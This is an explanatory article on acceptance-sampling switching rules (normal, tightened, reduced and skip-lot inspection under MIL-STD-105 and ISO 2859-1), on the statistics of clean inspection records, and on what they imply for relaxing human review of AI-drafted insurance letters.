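# Switching rules and risk-based inspection intervals: how to relax review after a clean record

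## What a clean record proves, and why loosening needs a rule

Switching rules are written rules that make inspection stricter or lighter according to recent results. A factory that has delivered good batches for a while may test fewer items from each batch, and an airline may leave more flying hours between checks of a part. Refineries and nuclear plants also lengthen some inspection intervals, often using risk-based inspection, in which engineers weigh how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. Sampling standards for manufactured goods define normal, tightened and reduced levels of inspection. People who check the output of AI systems would now also like to check less after a good record, and they need to know how much less the record justifies.

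Suppose a reviewer at an insurance company checks letters that an AI system drafts to customers. The system drafts ten letters each working day, and the reviewer compares each one with the customer's policy, looking for wrong statements of what the policy covers. After six months and 1,250 letters, the reviewer has found no such error. By then, the reviewer no longer opens the policy for routine claims, reads only the paragraph that states the sum, and on busy afternoons approves letters after just a glance. Nobody decided to relax the review, and officially every letter still gets a full check.

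*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports similar accounts from 12 regular users of generative AI. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one said. The interviewees checked more when the stakes were high and less when they were short of time, and repeated success made further checking seem not worth the effort. One went back to verifying sources after an AI system cited an article that did not exist, but the interviews don't show how long such renewed care lasts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related condition, "oversight saturation", which can set in long before any failure gets through. AI agents work faster than people can review, and they request approval so often that people start granting it by reflex.

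### Informal drift and written rules

The insurance reviewer's case is an example of informal drift, in which checking loosens through habit and past success, without a decision, a criterion or any event that would bring the stricter checking back. Accident researchers have two older terms for similar processes.

In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan traces the loss of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003 to the normalization of deviance, in which engineers and managers repeatedly redefined a departure from expected performance as an acceptable risk. In Challenger's case, the departure was erosion of the O-rings, which are rubber seals in the booster rockets. Every safe return strengthened the belief that the erosion was harmless.

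The idea of practical drift comes from *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook's study of the day in April 1994 when two US fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people aboard. Snook defines it as the "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure", and concludes that everyone involved had behaved much as theory would predict. The International Civil Aviation Organization's *Safety Management Manual* (2018) adopts the idea, along with Snook's view that drift occurs in every system. People make a system work from day to day by adapting procedures that do not quite fit, and some of their workarounds bypass a safeguard. The manual recommends audits and observation to find the gap between practice and procedure, preferably early.

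In Snook's case, the procedure stayed the same while practice moved away from it. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that Vaughan expected the archives to show NASA managers breaking rules, but instead found a decision-making structure that the agency consistently followed. Before each launch, a formal, adversarial review vetted the engineering risks. But the reviewers depended on the project groups for their information, so they ratified the groups' judgement that the shuttle could fly with eroded seals.

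So a written procedure is not enough protection by itself. A rule for loosening has to specify in advance what evidence allows less checking, how large each reduction is, the minimum level of checking, and which event raises it again (the return trigger). For the insurance letters, the rule might be to check a random half after 1,250 consecutive letters without an error, never check fewer than one in ten, and go back to checking every letter after any error. If the rule doesn't specify the evidence required, an organisation can loosen checks through official channels on almost no evidence, as Alaska Airlines did before Flight 261 crashed in 2000.

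The definition of an error must also stay fixed. Richard Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, describes how one criterion was weakened. NASA seems originally to have certified an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had each run twice that long without failure, and US aviation regulators counted a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. Then cracks appeared in the blades of a fuel pump, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. The new limit for those blades became 1,375 seconds, which dropped the factor of two and allowed blades to run for as long as one that had already cracked. Defenders of the limit argued that only a completely fractured blade was a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed.

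Some safety researchers think talk of drift is one-sided. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, a teaching page on risk engineering, quotes Sidney Dekker's remark that as many deviations from procedure may precede safe outcomes as accidents; investigators find them after an accident because that is when they look. Erik Hollnagel goes further, arguing that the drift is normally towards success, as people learn to handle uncertainty. They have a point, since the insurance reviewer may well have learned which letters need checking against the policy. But the company has no record of which letters got which check, so nobody, including the reviewer, can tell whether a lighter check reflected learning or fatigue. A rule could apply the same insight by naming the kinds of letter that may get a lighter check.

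### Samples, lots and the OC curve

In sampling inspection, a lot is a batch of items from one process, such as a month's letters, which an inspector accepts or rejects based on a sample. A nonconforming item is one that fails a stated requirement, in this case a letter that misstates the cover. The sample must be random, so that every item in the lot has the same chance of selection. If a reviewer picks only short, familiar letters, the results don't show whether the other letters are correct. The acceptance number is the largest number of nonconforming items the sample can contain for the lot to pass. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* defines a plan by its sample size and acceptance number.

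No such plan sorts lots perfectly. Its operating characteristic (OC) curve gives the probability that it accepts a lot, drawn against the true percentage nonconforming. For a large lot in which a fraction p of the items is nonconforming, the chance of finding exactly d of them in a sample of n is

P(d) = [n! / (d! (n − d)!)] × p^d × (1 − p)^(n − d)

and the chance of acceptance is the sum of these terms from d = 0 up to the acceptance number. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, works this out for a sample of 52 and an acceptance number of 3. The right-hand column below applies the formula to a stricter plan, with the same sample and an acceptance number of zero.

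| True share nonconforming | Chance of acceptance, 3 or fewer allowed | Chance of acceptance, none allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.8% | 59% |
| 3% | 93% | 21% |
| 5% | 74% | 7% |
| 7% | 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 22% | 0.4% |

The first plan passes a lot with 5% nonconforming about three times in four. The stricter plan stops nearly all such lots, but it also rejects 41% of lots with only 1% nonconforming. Statisticians call the chance of rejecting a good lot the producer's risk and the chance of passing a bad one the consumer's risk. What counts as good is a matter of agreement. The acceptance quality limit (AQL) is the worst long-run percentage of nonconforming items that a scheme treats as satisfactory. To lower both risks at once, the inspector has to take a larger sample.

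### The arithmetic of zero findings

A clean record is a sample in which the inspector found no errors. If each item has a chance p of being wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n checks is (1 − p)^n. If one letter in 100 is wrong, a reviewer still has about an 8% chance of checking 250 letters without finding an error. That chance rises to about 29% if one letter in 200 is wrong.

The record's upper bound on p is the value at which a run this clean would have a 5% chance, the conventional threshold for a surprise. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, credit this "rule of three" to a 1983 medical article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. When some surgeons began to claim no deaths in their series of endoscopic operations, Eypasch, Lefering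 and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that an unseen complication can still happen, and recommended 3/n as the maximum risk whenever n is above 30.

For 250 clean letters the bound is 1.2%, and for 1,250 it is 0.24%. After six clean months, the insurance company can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about one letter in 400 is wrong. An error rate at that bound would mean about 24 errors in the next 10,000 letters. A single wrong letter in 250 raises the bound from 1.2% to about 1.9%.

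The bound is a worst case, and the true rate is probably lower. Quigley and colleagues suggest 2/(5n) as a best estimate when no events have been observed, which gives 0.16% for 250 letters. They object that anyone who relies on 3/n needs too much data before concluding that a new treatment is an improvement. That objection is fair for comparing treatments, but someone deciding whether to stop checking has more reason to plan for the worst case, because once checking stops, there will be no new results to correct an optimistic estimate.

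Vaughan notes that NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without a failure before Challenger. That record was weak evidence of safety. Twenty-four flights are too few for the shortcut, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of about 12% on the chance of failure per flight. According to Feynman, working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, and management put it at 1 in 100,000. If the engineers were right, there was still a 79% chance of 24 safe flights, so the record was very little help in choosing between the two estimates. Feynman compared the reasoning to taking comfort from surviving the first pull of the trigger in Russian roulette. The record was also clean only if NASA counted nothing but lost shuttles. *Rasmussen and practical drift* reports O-ring damage on 14 of the 24 earlier flights, so the record would not have been clean if NASA had treated a damaged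 seal as a nonconforming item.

### What the arithmetic assumes

According to the textbook *Statistics for Business*, the rule of three requires independent events, two possible outcomes, and a constant probability. For inspection, the checker must also be able to recognise an error when there is one.

Errors in machine-made work can easily be dependent. Suppose the 1,250 letters came from ten templates and every letter from a faulty template is wrong. The reviewer then has only ten independent observations. Even if all ten templates are clean, up to about a quarter of the templates the system might use next could still be faulty.

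Assuming a constant probability means assuming that the process does not change. A new version of the AI model, a new type of policy or a different group of customers starts a new record, and the old one still applies only as far as someone can argue that the change does not matter. Challenger lifted off at 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine, after engineers working from data on earlier flights had advised against any launch below 53°F. Feynman made the same point about the shuttle's software, the part of the programme whose checking he admired most. Its testers had found unexpected errors only about six times during verification, and managers had begun to suggest cutting the expensive tests. Feynman thought NASA should resist, because even a small change to one part of a program can produce errors in another. He advised NASA to save money by asking for fewer changes instead.

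In AI review, the weakest of these assumptions is that the checker will notice defects. Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's work was correct, some contained a defect that made the checks fail visibly, and some contained a silent defect that passed the checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident, sometimes after running generic checks that could not have exposed the fault. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of people verifying an agent that operates a computer. Those participants also missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and raised their confidence, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy.

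If the reviewer notices only a share s of the errors, the chance of no finding is (1 − sp)^n and the bound rises to about 3/(sn). For a reviewer who catches one error in five, 1,250 clean letters provide only as much evidence as 250 would for a perfect reviewer. As informal drift lowers s month by month, the reviewer finds fewer errors, so the record looks better but is weaker evidence. The experimenters could measure what their participants missed because they knew where the defects were. The insurance company can't do this because it doesn't know which letters contain errors, and it would count zero findings whether the letters were faultless or the reviewer had stopped reading.

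### Less checking, less evidence

Loosening review gives a company less information, even when a careful reviewer follows a proper rule. Suppose the company cuts the review rate, the share of outputs that a human examines, to a random one in ten. At ten letters a day, that is one check a day. A new run of 250 clean checks took five weeks under full review, but now it takes 2,500 letters and about a year of working days. Renewing the 0.24% bound takes 12,500 letters and five years, and few AI systems stay unchanged that long.

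Reviewing fewer letters delays the discovery of errors in the same proportion. If the error rate jumped to 5%, a reviewer who read every letter would find the first error after 20 letters on average, or two working days, and could stop that letter before it went out. A reviewer who read one letter in ten would find the first error after 200 letters on average, or four weeks. About ten of those letters would be wrong, and nine would have reached customers without review.

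The number of checks matters far more here than the percentage, so large operations can use low review rates. A company that sends 10,000 letters a day and checks 1% of them still makes 100 checks daily. If its error rate jumped to 5%, it would on average find the first error within a few hours, but by then it would have sent about 2,000 letters, about 100 of them wrong.

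## The sampling standards: normal, tightened and reduced inspection

An army that buys ammunition cannot test every shell, because the test destroys it. It has to judge each lot by a sample and decide whether a manufacturer with years of good shells should face smaller samples than a newcomer. During the Second World War, US military buyers began using printed sampling tables. The civilian standards developed from those tables contain the best-known switching rules.

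### From wartime tables to ISO 2859-1

The methods go back to work at Bell Labs in the 1930s, according to *Military Standard 105* (2022). Quality Magazine dates the Army Service Forces inspection tables to 1942 and 1943. These tables grew into Military Standard 105 (MIL-STD-105), whose versions A to E appeared in 1950, 1958, 1961, 1963 and 1989. A joint group from the armed forces of the United States, Britain and Canada wrote version D, the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963). "By attributes" means the inspector classifies each item as good or bad, or counts its defects, rather than measuring how good it is.

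Civilian firms adopted the standard widely, and in 1995 the military cancelled it in favour of civilian versions. EverySpec's *MIL-STD-105 Rev. E* reproduces the cancellation notice, which referred buyers to standards such as Z1.4. The catalogue entry for the version of Z1.4 then in force, the American Society for Quality's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1993), describes its procedures as "completely compatible" with the military ones.

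The other main descendant is ISO 2859-1, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first issued under that number in 1989 and revised in 1999. ISO published the third edition, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), in January 2026. According to ASTM's *Preservation of the Military Standards for Acceptance Sampling*, both branches kept the basic military tables, but details of the switching rules and some acceptance numbers changed. The American branch has changed less. According to Vandenbemden's *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, the current Z1.4 is the 2003 text, reaffirmed in 2018, with a revision planned to follow ISO's. For now, the two current standards share their basic tables but have different rules for when a buyer may inspect less.

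The 2026 edition keeps normal, tightened and reduced inspection, the switches among them, and the rule for stopping inspection. Its main addition is skip-lot inspection, in which the inspector examines only a randomly chosen fraction of lots and accepts the rest unexamined. Skip-lot inspection used to have a separate standard but is now a further step in the switching rules, open only to qualified producers and products. ISO mentions no new thresholds for the older switches in its list of main changes, so the figures below are the established ones.

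### Tightening and stopping

Every new series of lots starts at normal inspection unless the responsible authority orders otherwise. That authority is whoever the contract puts in charge of the sampling. In the final draft of ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes*, it may be the buyer, an independent body or even the producer.

SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* charts the switches. Inspection moves from normal to tightened when two of five or fewer consecutive lots fail. "Or fewer" means the switch happens at the second failure, so if the first two lots both fail, the third gets tightened inspection.

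Only a lot's first inspection counts toward the producer's record. A producer may sort a rejected lot item by item, remove the bad ones and submit it again. If a pass on resubmission counted, a producer with a poor process could restore a good record by sorting.

In many of the plans, tightened inspection keeps the sample size the same but lowers the acceptance number, so the same result is more likely to fail the lot. ISO describes the purpose as "economic and psychological pressure" on the producer to improve the process. Inspection returns to normal after five consecutive lots pass.

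Under ISO's rule, sampling stops if five lots fail while inspection is tightened. It resumes, at the tightened level, only after the producer has acted to improve the process and the responsible authority has agreed that the action is likely to work. The Department of Defense's 1963 rule stopped inspection after ten consecutive lots had stayed on tightened, so it limited how long a producer could remain in difficulty rather than how many lots could fail. Under either rule, the buyer eventually stops relying on samples to catch bad lots from a poor process.

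### Earning reduced inspection

The way to lighter inspection runs through a points system, the switching score, which arrived with ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999). The score starts at zero when normal inspection begins, and the inspector updates it after every lot. In a plan that takes a single sample from each lot, the rule depends on the acceptance number:

- If the acceptance number is 2 or more, a lot earns 3 points when it would also have passed at the next stricter AQL in the tables. Otherwise the score goes back to zero, even if the lot has passed.
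- If the acceptance number is 0 or 1, a lot earns 2 points when it passes, and the score goes back to zero when it fails.

The producer becomes eligible for reduced inspection at 30 points, which take at least ten lots to earn under the first rule and fifteen under the second. The second rule requires more lots because, when a plan allows no more than one bad item, a comfortable pass is hard to tell from a narrow one.

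Reduced inspection also requires production to be running at a steady rate, presumably because a plant that stops may restart with different staff, materials or machine settings. The responsible authority must also consider reduced inspection desirable, and can refuse it whatever the score.

Inspection returns from reduced to normal if a single lot fails, if production becomes irregular or delayed, or if the authority believes another condition warrants it. Some of these events provide no evidence about the quality of the items so far, but they make the old record a worse guide to the next lot.

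### Twenty-five lots of seals

Suppose a pump maker buys rubber seals from one supplier in lots of 2,000, with an AQL of 1.0%. For lots of 1,201 to 3,200 items at the ordinary inspection level, the tables set a sample of 125 under normal inspection and allow up to 3 nonconforming items. Tightened inspection uses the same sample size but allows only 2. Reduced inspection uses a sample of 50 and, in ISO's tables, also allows 2. At the next stricter AQL, 0.65%, a sample of 125 may contain up to 2 nonconforming items. A lot therefore earns 3 points if its sample contains 0, 1 or 2 nonconforming seals.

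| Lot | Level | Sample (most allowed) | Nonconforming found | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | 125 (3) | 1 | Accepted | 3 |
| 2 | Normal | 125 (3) | 4 | Not accepted | 0 |
| 3 | Normal | 125 (3) | 2 | Accepted | 3 |
| 4 | Normal | 125 (3) | 5 | Not accepted; tightened from lot 5 | – |
| 5 | Tightened | 125 (2) | 3 | Not accepted | – |
| 6–10 | Tightened | 125 (2) | 1, 0, 2, 1, 1 | All accepted; normal from lot 11 | – |
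| 11 | Normal | 125 (3) | 1 | Accepted | 3 |
| 12 | Normal | 125 (3) | 3 | Accepted | 0 |
| 13–22 | Normal | 125 (3) | 1, 0, 2, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 2, 1 | All accepted; reduced from lot 23 | 30 |
| 23–24 | Reduced | 50 (2) | 0, 1 | Both accepted | – |
| 25 | Reduced | 50 (2) | 3 | Not accepted; normal from lot 26 | – |

Lots 5 and 12 each had 3 bad seals in a sample of 125. Lot 5 failed because inspection was tightened, while lot 12 passed, but so narrowly that the supplier's score was reset to zero. Without that reset, reduced inspection could have started two lots earlier.

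The pump maker checked 2,900 seals in this run, only 225 fewer than if every lot had received a sample of 125. After lot 25, the supplier needs at least ten more good lots to return to samples of 50. Reduced inspection is worthwhile only when a process stays good for a long time, and a supplier whose quality fluctuates around the AQL will be on normal inspection most of the time.

Lot 25 would have had a different result in 1963, when the military tables for reduced inspection left a gap between the acceptance and rejection numbers. In this plan, a lot was accepted with 1 bad item and rejected with 4. If the inspector found 2 or 3, the lot passed but the next one went back to normal inspection. The gap gave an early warning without the producer having a lot rejected. ISO removed it in 1999, so the only sampling result that now ends reduced inspection is a rejected lot.

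### The older test for reduction

The switching score replaced a two-part test. Under the Department of Defense rules, the preceding ten lots all had to pass under normal inspection, and the total number of bad items in their samples could not exceed a "limit number" from a table. For ten samples of 125 at an AQL of 1.0%, that number is 7. The rules already required steady production and the authority's consent.

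The seals would have failed the old test because the samples from lots 13 to 22 contained 9 bad seals in total, even though every lot passed. The old test would have allowed 3 bad seals in one sample if the other nine samples had contained no more than 4 between them. Because the score is based on each lot separately rather than on the total, a supplier could in principle reach 30 points with exactly 2 bad seals in every sample, which is 1.6% of the seals checked and well over the AQL.

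Users can easily leave out the limit number, which is half of the old test. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)* charts the American rules but gives ten accepted lots as the only condition for reduced inspection. The table shows the effect of this omission. It uses the binomial formula to give the chance that any particular run of ten lots would satisfy each test, with samples of 125.

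| True share nonconforming | Ten lots accepted, nothing more | Ten lots accepted and no more than 7 bad items | Switching score of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 96% | 70% | 77% |
| 1.0% | 68% | 7% | 25% |
| 2.0% | 6% | under 0.1% | 0.2% |

A good process, with half the permitted share of bad items, does about equally well under the old limit-number test and the score. At the AQL itself, the score lets through three or four times as many runs as the old test. Requiring only ten accepted lots would be a poor test, because it would relax inspection for most runs from a process that only just meets the standard. These odds are for a single run. A supplier who stays on normal inspection for a hundred lots gets many chances to qualify and will eventually have a lucky stretch.

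ISO defines reduced inspection as a level for producers whose results indicate better quality than the standard requires. The record in the example is only weak evidence of this. Nine bad seals in 1,250 is 0.72%, but the 95% upper bound, the same kind of bound as 3/n for a clean record, is about 1.3%. For 7 bad seals the bound is just above 1.0%, so the old limit number requires nearly 95% confidence that the process meets its AQL. The score requires less evidence and is easier to keep, since the inspector needs only a running total.

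Both tests count lots, and the sample from each lot can be small. For lots of 51 to 90 items at an AQL of 1.0%, normal inspection takes a sample of 13 and allows no bad items. Fifteen such lots reach 30 points after 195 clean checks, which give an upper bound of about 1.5%. A producer of small lots can therefore qualify for lighter inspection with less than a sixth of the checks that the seal supplier needed.

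### Why tightening is automatic and reduction is not

ISO describes tightening as an "automatic protection to the consumer" and lighter inspection as an incentive at the discretion of the responsible authority. When two lots fail, the authority must switch to tightened inspection. It doesn't have to decide whether the failures were bad luck or listen to the producer's explanation, so commercial pressure or a long friendship with the supplier can't delay the switch.

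Moving to reduced inspection also takes more evidence than returning to normal inspection. The move requires at least ten good lots, while a single bad lot triggers the return. That bad lot may well be a fluke, but a mistaken return does little harm. In the example, it adds 75 checks per lot for at least ten lots, or at least 750 in total. It is also uncommon for a good supplier, since a process running exactly at the AQL would fail a reduced sample only about once in 70 lots. A mistaken relaxation can do more harm, because the buyer then has less evidence to reveal the mistake.

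This discretion gives producers less reason to work for lighter inspection, because they cannot count on it after 30 points. If the buyer pays for the inspection, the producer may gain little from the change anyway. Many producers probably have a stronger incentive to avoid tightened inspection and rejected lots. The arrangement is also weak when the producer is the responsible authority, because the same organisation then earns the relaxation and approves it.

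Unlike the insurance reviewer who gradually stopped opening the policy, someone using the scheme has to decide that reduced inspection is desirable, on a known date and with a score to support the decision. If the decision turns out badly, the company can find it and reverse it. This practical advantage doesn't depend on the scheme's statistics.

### Skip-lot inspection

Reduced inspection takes fewer items from every lot, while skip-lot inspection leaves some lots uninspected. ISO's final draft sets the fraction at two lots in five, selected at random, once the ten preceding lots have met the criteria.

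For the seals, the inspector would check an average of 50 per lot under either method. Reduced inspection takes 50 from every lot, while skip-lot takes the normal sample of 125 from two lots in five. Reduced inspection therefore gives the buyer some information about every lot, but under skip-lot three lots in five are accepted without inspection. If the process suddenly went bad under skip-lot, there would be a 22% chance that the inspector opened none of the next three lots. However, skip-lot provides a larger sample from each lot that is opened and saves the fixed costs of visiting and unpacking the others.

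Because the buyer accepts some lots without inspecting them, the standards require more than a good record. To qualify under the separate skip-lot standard, Part 3 of ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2005), a supplier must, for example, have a documented quality system that can detect and correct shifts in quality, and must not have gone through any change that might harm quality. ISO assumes that the supplier inspects every lot as part of this system, which is why the buyer may skip some.

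The product must also qualify. Its design must be stable, and by default it must have been in essentially continuous production, at the AQL or better, for six months. Tightened inspection at any point in the qualification period disqualifies it. At least ten consecutive lots must have passed, and the product must earn 50 points within 20 lots on a stricter score. A lot earns 5 points if it would have passed at an AQL two steps tighter, and 3 points if it would have passed at only one step tighter.

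On that scale, each lot of seals earns 5 points if the sample has 0 or 1 bad items and 3 points if it has 2. Lots 13 to 22 would have earned 46 points, so the record that qualified the seals for reduced inspection falls just short for skip-lot. If the supplier ships one lot a week, the tightened inspection of lots 5 to 10 would disqualify the seals anyway.

ISO requires a product assessment even when the supplier has a certified quality management system, and calls for repeat verification at agreed intervals. Under the 2005 scheme, between one lot in two and one lot in five was inspected. The 2026 edition moves skip-lot sampling into the main standard, with a single rate of two lots in five and its own requirements for qualifying producers and products.

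US regulators use a similar scheme for food containers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Description and qualification*, inspectors formally examine only half or a quarter of the lots. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Flow diagram for skip lot sampling and inspection* requires random selection and forbids taking every other lot or every fourth lot. A producer who could predict the inspector's choice could send the best work on inspection days. The regulation also permits only normal inspection of the selected lots, so a producer cannot get both fewer inspections and smaller samples.

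### Critical defects and separate processes

All these plans accept some lots that contain bad items, which is tolerable when the defect is a scratched casing but not when it may make a grenade explode in someone's hand. In 1963 the Department of Defense defined a critical defect as one likely to make a product unsafe for the people who use, maintain or depend on it, or to stop a major item such as a ship or tank from doing its job. For such defects the authority could require the supplier to inspect every unit. The buyer kept the right to inspect every unit itself, and to reject a lot as soon as it found one critical defect.

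ISO's current edition still has a special reservation for critical classes, and the 2005 skip-lot standard excluded any product with a critical class, so lighter inspection was never meant for every kind of error. ISO also suggests grading nonconformities by seriousness, with a very small AQL for the most serious class and larger AQLs for less serious classes. Under the military rules, each class switched independently, so a product could be on reduced inspection for cosmetic marks while it was on tightened inspection for leaks.

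A record also applies only to one source. ISO intends its scheme for a continuing series of lots from one producer using one production process, and tells users with several producers or processes to apply it to each separately. If the pump maker's supplier moved half of its production to a second factory, the score of 30 would give no information about seals from the new site. Pooling lots from both factories could also hide a problem at the new one, since good lots from the old factory would keep interrupting the run of bad lots.

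The military and ISO standards both cover data, records and administrative procedures as well as manufactured goods. A month's letters from the insurance company could therefore form a lot, provided they came from one process.

### Normal tables without the switching rules

Good figures on how many users apply the switching rules are hard to find. Chirico (2018), in *Using MIL-STD-105 As a Process Control Procedure*, calls the standard "misunderstood and misapplied", but that is one engineer's judgement and doesn't measure how often users ignore the rules. US food-container regulations legally require the switch to tightened inspection, so at least some inspectors have to apply it.

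The switching rules could fall out of use because they require extra record-keeping. A buyer needs only a lot size and an AQL to read a sample size and acceptance number from the normal table. To switch, someone has to keep an up-to-date record of past lots for each supplier and each process, even when different inspectors handle different deliveries. A buyer who orders a single shipment has no series of lots to base a switch on. In 1999, ISO advised such buyers to consult the OC curves and find a plan with enough protection for one lot, or to use the part of the standard written for isolated lots.

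Using the normal table alone favours the producer. ISO explains that the acceptance criterion for normal inspection is meant to give a producer whose process is better than the AQL a high probability of acceptance. The buyer's protection against a worse process comes mainly from tightening and from the rule that stops inspection. Without them, a seal supplier with 2% bad items, twice the AQL, would still get about three lots in four accepted for as long as the contract lasted. A note to ISO's definition of the AQL limits the concept to schemes with rules for switching and discontinuation, so a contract that specifies "AQL 1.0%" but uses only the normal table misapplies it.

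## How much protection the switching rules give

For a supplier with 2% bad seals, twice the AQL, the switching rules should lower the share of lots accepted, because failed lots lead to tightened inspection and eventually to a stop. The size of the drop depends on how much time the supplier spends at each level, which depends on the quality of the seals.

### Averaging over the levels

The usual analysis treats the switching rules as a Markov chain. Each inspection level is a state, and the chance of moving to another state after a lot depends only on the current one. If the true share of bad items stays constant, so do these chances, and in the long run a fixed share of the supplier's lots is inspected at each level. The scheme's overall acceptance rate is the average of the acceptance rates at each level, weighted by those shares.

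A simplified scheme with two levels is easy to work out by hand. Suppose that one failed lot moves the supplier from normal to tightened inspection, and one accepted lot moves it back. Call the chance of acceptance PN under normal inspection and PT under tightened inspection, and let x be the share of lots on normal. In the long run, the supplier leaves normal inspection as often as it returns, so

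x × (1 − PN) = (1 − x) × PT, which gives x = PT / (1 − PN + PT)

For seals that are 2% bad, PN is 0.759 and PT is 0.543, so x is 0.543 / (0.241 + 0.543), or 0.69. The acceptance rate is 0.69 × 0.759 + 0.31 × 0.543, which is also 0.69. The two numbers are equal because in this scheme a lot gets normal inspection exactly when the previous lot passed.

| True share nonconforming | Accepted, normal only | Accepted, tightened only | Accepted, simplified switching |
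|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 87% | 96% |
| 2% | 76% | 54% | 69% |
| 3% | 48% | 27% | 34% |

The improvement at 2% is modest because the tightened plan is only slightly stricter than the normal one. *Sampling Inspection Schemes with Switching Rules for Life Tests* (Pavithra and Vijayaraghavan, 2025) applies the same formula to a scheme with a much larger difference between the two plans. Its example is a 45-minute test of car voltage regulators, with 28 regulators per lot under normal inspection, 144 under tightened, and no failures allowed at either level. If 2.1% of the regulators would fail the test, testing 28 from every lot would pass 56% of lots, but the scheme passes only about 10%. A good producer rarely has to test the larger sample, but a producer with this failure rate who is put on tightened inspection needs about 20 lots on average to get one accepted.

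A model of the actual military and ISO rules needs more than one state per level, because the next move also depends on recent results. On normal inspection, a failed lot leads to tightening only if another lot failed among the previous four, so the state has to include how recently a lot failed. *A Cost Analysis of Sampling Inspection Under Military Standard 105D* (Brown and Rutemiller, 1973) builds such a chain for each level and then links the three. The limit number for reduced inspection was the hardest part to model, because the chain had to track how the ten-lot total of bad items changed as each new lot replaced an old one. In one of the paper's examples, with quality exactly at the AQL, only 8.9% of runs of ten accepted lots also met the limit.

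### The seal supplier in the long run

*Tables for Determining Expected Cost Per Unit under MIL-STD-105D Single Sampling Schemes* (Brown and Rutemiller, 1974) gives results for many plans, including the one the pump maker uses for its seals. The tables use the 1963 rules, with all three levels and a stop after ten consecutive lots on tightened inspection.

| True share nonconforming | Lots rejected while sampling continues | Average sample per lot | Average number of lots before sampling stops |
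|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 68 | about 7 million |
| 1.0% | 3.7% | 117 | 1,314 |
| 1.5% | 15.9% | 125 | 67 |
| 2.0% | 34.5% | 125 | 23 |
| 3.0% | 66.4% | 125 | 14 |

When 2% of seals are bad, the pump maker still accepts about 65% of lots while sampling continues, compared with 76% under the normal table alone. Most of the additional protection comes from the stop, which happens after 23 lots on average, about 15 of them accepted. A supplier at the AQL would get more than 1,300 lots before the stop, or 25 years at one lot a week.

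A merely adequate supplier gains little from reduced inspection, as the third column shows. At the AQL, the average sample is only 7% smaller than the normal 125, compared with 46% smaller at half the AQL. The buyer therefore saves most of its inspection effort on suppliers well inside the standard.

Poor quality also costs the producer money if it pays for the inspection. Brown and Rutemiller (1973) give the example of a foundry that has to meet an AQL of 4% for cracked castings and must check every casting in a rejected lot. If its share of cracked castings rises from 4% to 5%, its inspection costs go up by 67%. This gives the producer a reason to improve long before the buyer stops sampling.

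Hobbs (1987), in *Inspection by Attributes*, says the scheme's true OC curve is a composite of the normal and tightened curves and lies between them. This holds only while sampling continues. If the ten lots after a stop count as rejected, the pump maker accepts about 46% of lots when 2% of items are bad, which is below the 54% for tightened inspection alone. A buyer comparing published acceptance rates has to check how the author counted the lots after a stop. The 2026 ISO edition no longer prints OC curves for individual plans and instead explains how to construct them, but it still includes curves for the whole scheme.

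### Were the rules too hard on good producers?

Japanese manufacturers complained that the 1963 military rules punished producers whose quality was acceptable. Brown and Rutemiller (1975), in *An analysis of the long range operating characteristics*, tested the complaint by comparing those rules with two proposed replacements. They used AQLs of 0.4%, 1.0%, 1.5% and 2.5%, and defect rates from 0.2 to 3 times the AQL. They assumed that after each stop the producer had to inspect every item in the next ten lots, and they counted those lots as rejected.

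The complaint had some basis, especially for smaller samples. Under the standard's code letter K, the sample is 125 items, and with an AQL of 0.4% a lot passes if the sample contains no more than one bad item. A producer exactly at that AQL has a 91% chance of passing each normal inspection, but about once every 47 lots of normal inspection, two chance failures will fall close enough together to trigger tightening. In the long run, the scheme accepts only 85.9% of this producer's lots.

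The Japanese Standards Association's rules tightened inspection only if a lot failed and the last five samples together contained a number of bad items that a producer at the AQL would reach about once in 200 times. The association also replaced the ten-lot limit on tightened inspection with a stop after five rejected lots, the stopping rule in ISO's current scheme.

Brown and Rutemiller removed the limit numbers to simplify the rules. Under their proposal, a producer qualified for reduced inspection after ten accepted lots from the start of normal inspection. After a rejection, the producer needed 14 accepted lots in a row, and a second rejection within the next four lots led to tightened inspection. The table gives their results for an AQL of 0.4% with reduced inspection in use. Letter N means a sample of 500, and the lot is accepted if the sample contains no more than five bad items.

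| Sample and true quality | Accepted, 1963 military rules | Accepted, Japanese rules | Accepted, Brown and Rutemiller's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| K (125), at the AQL | 85.9% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| K (125), twice the AQL | 43.0% | 35.5% | 43.4% |
| K (125), three times the AQL | 23.3% | 17.8% | 23.3% |
| N (500), at the AQL | 98.3% | 98.1% | 99.3% |
| N (500), twice the AQL | 44.0% | 29.4% | 64.1% |
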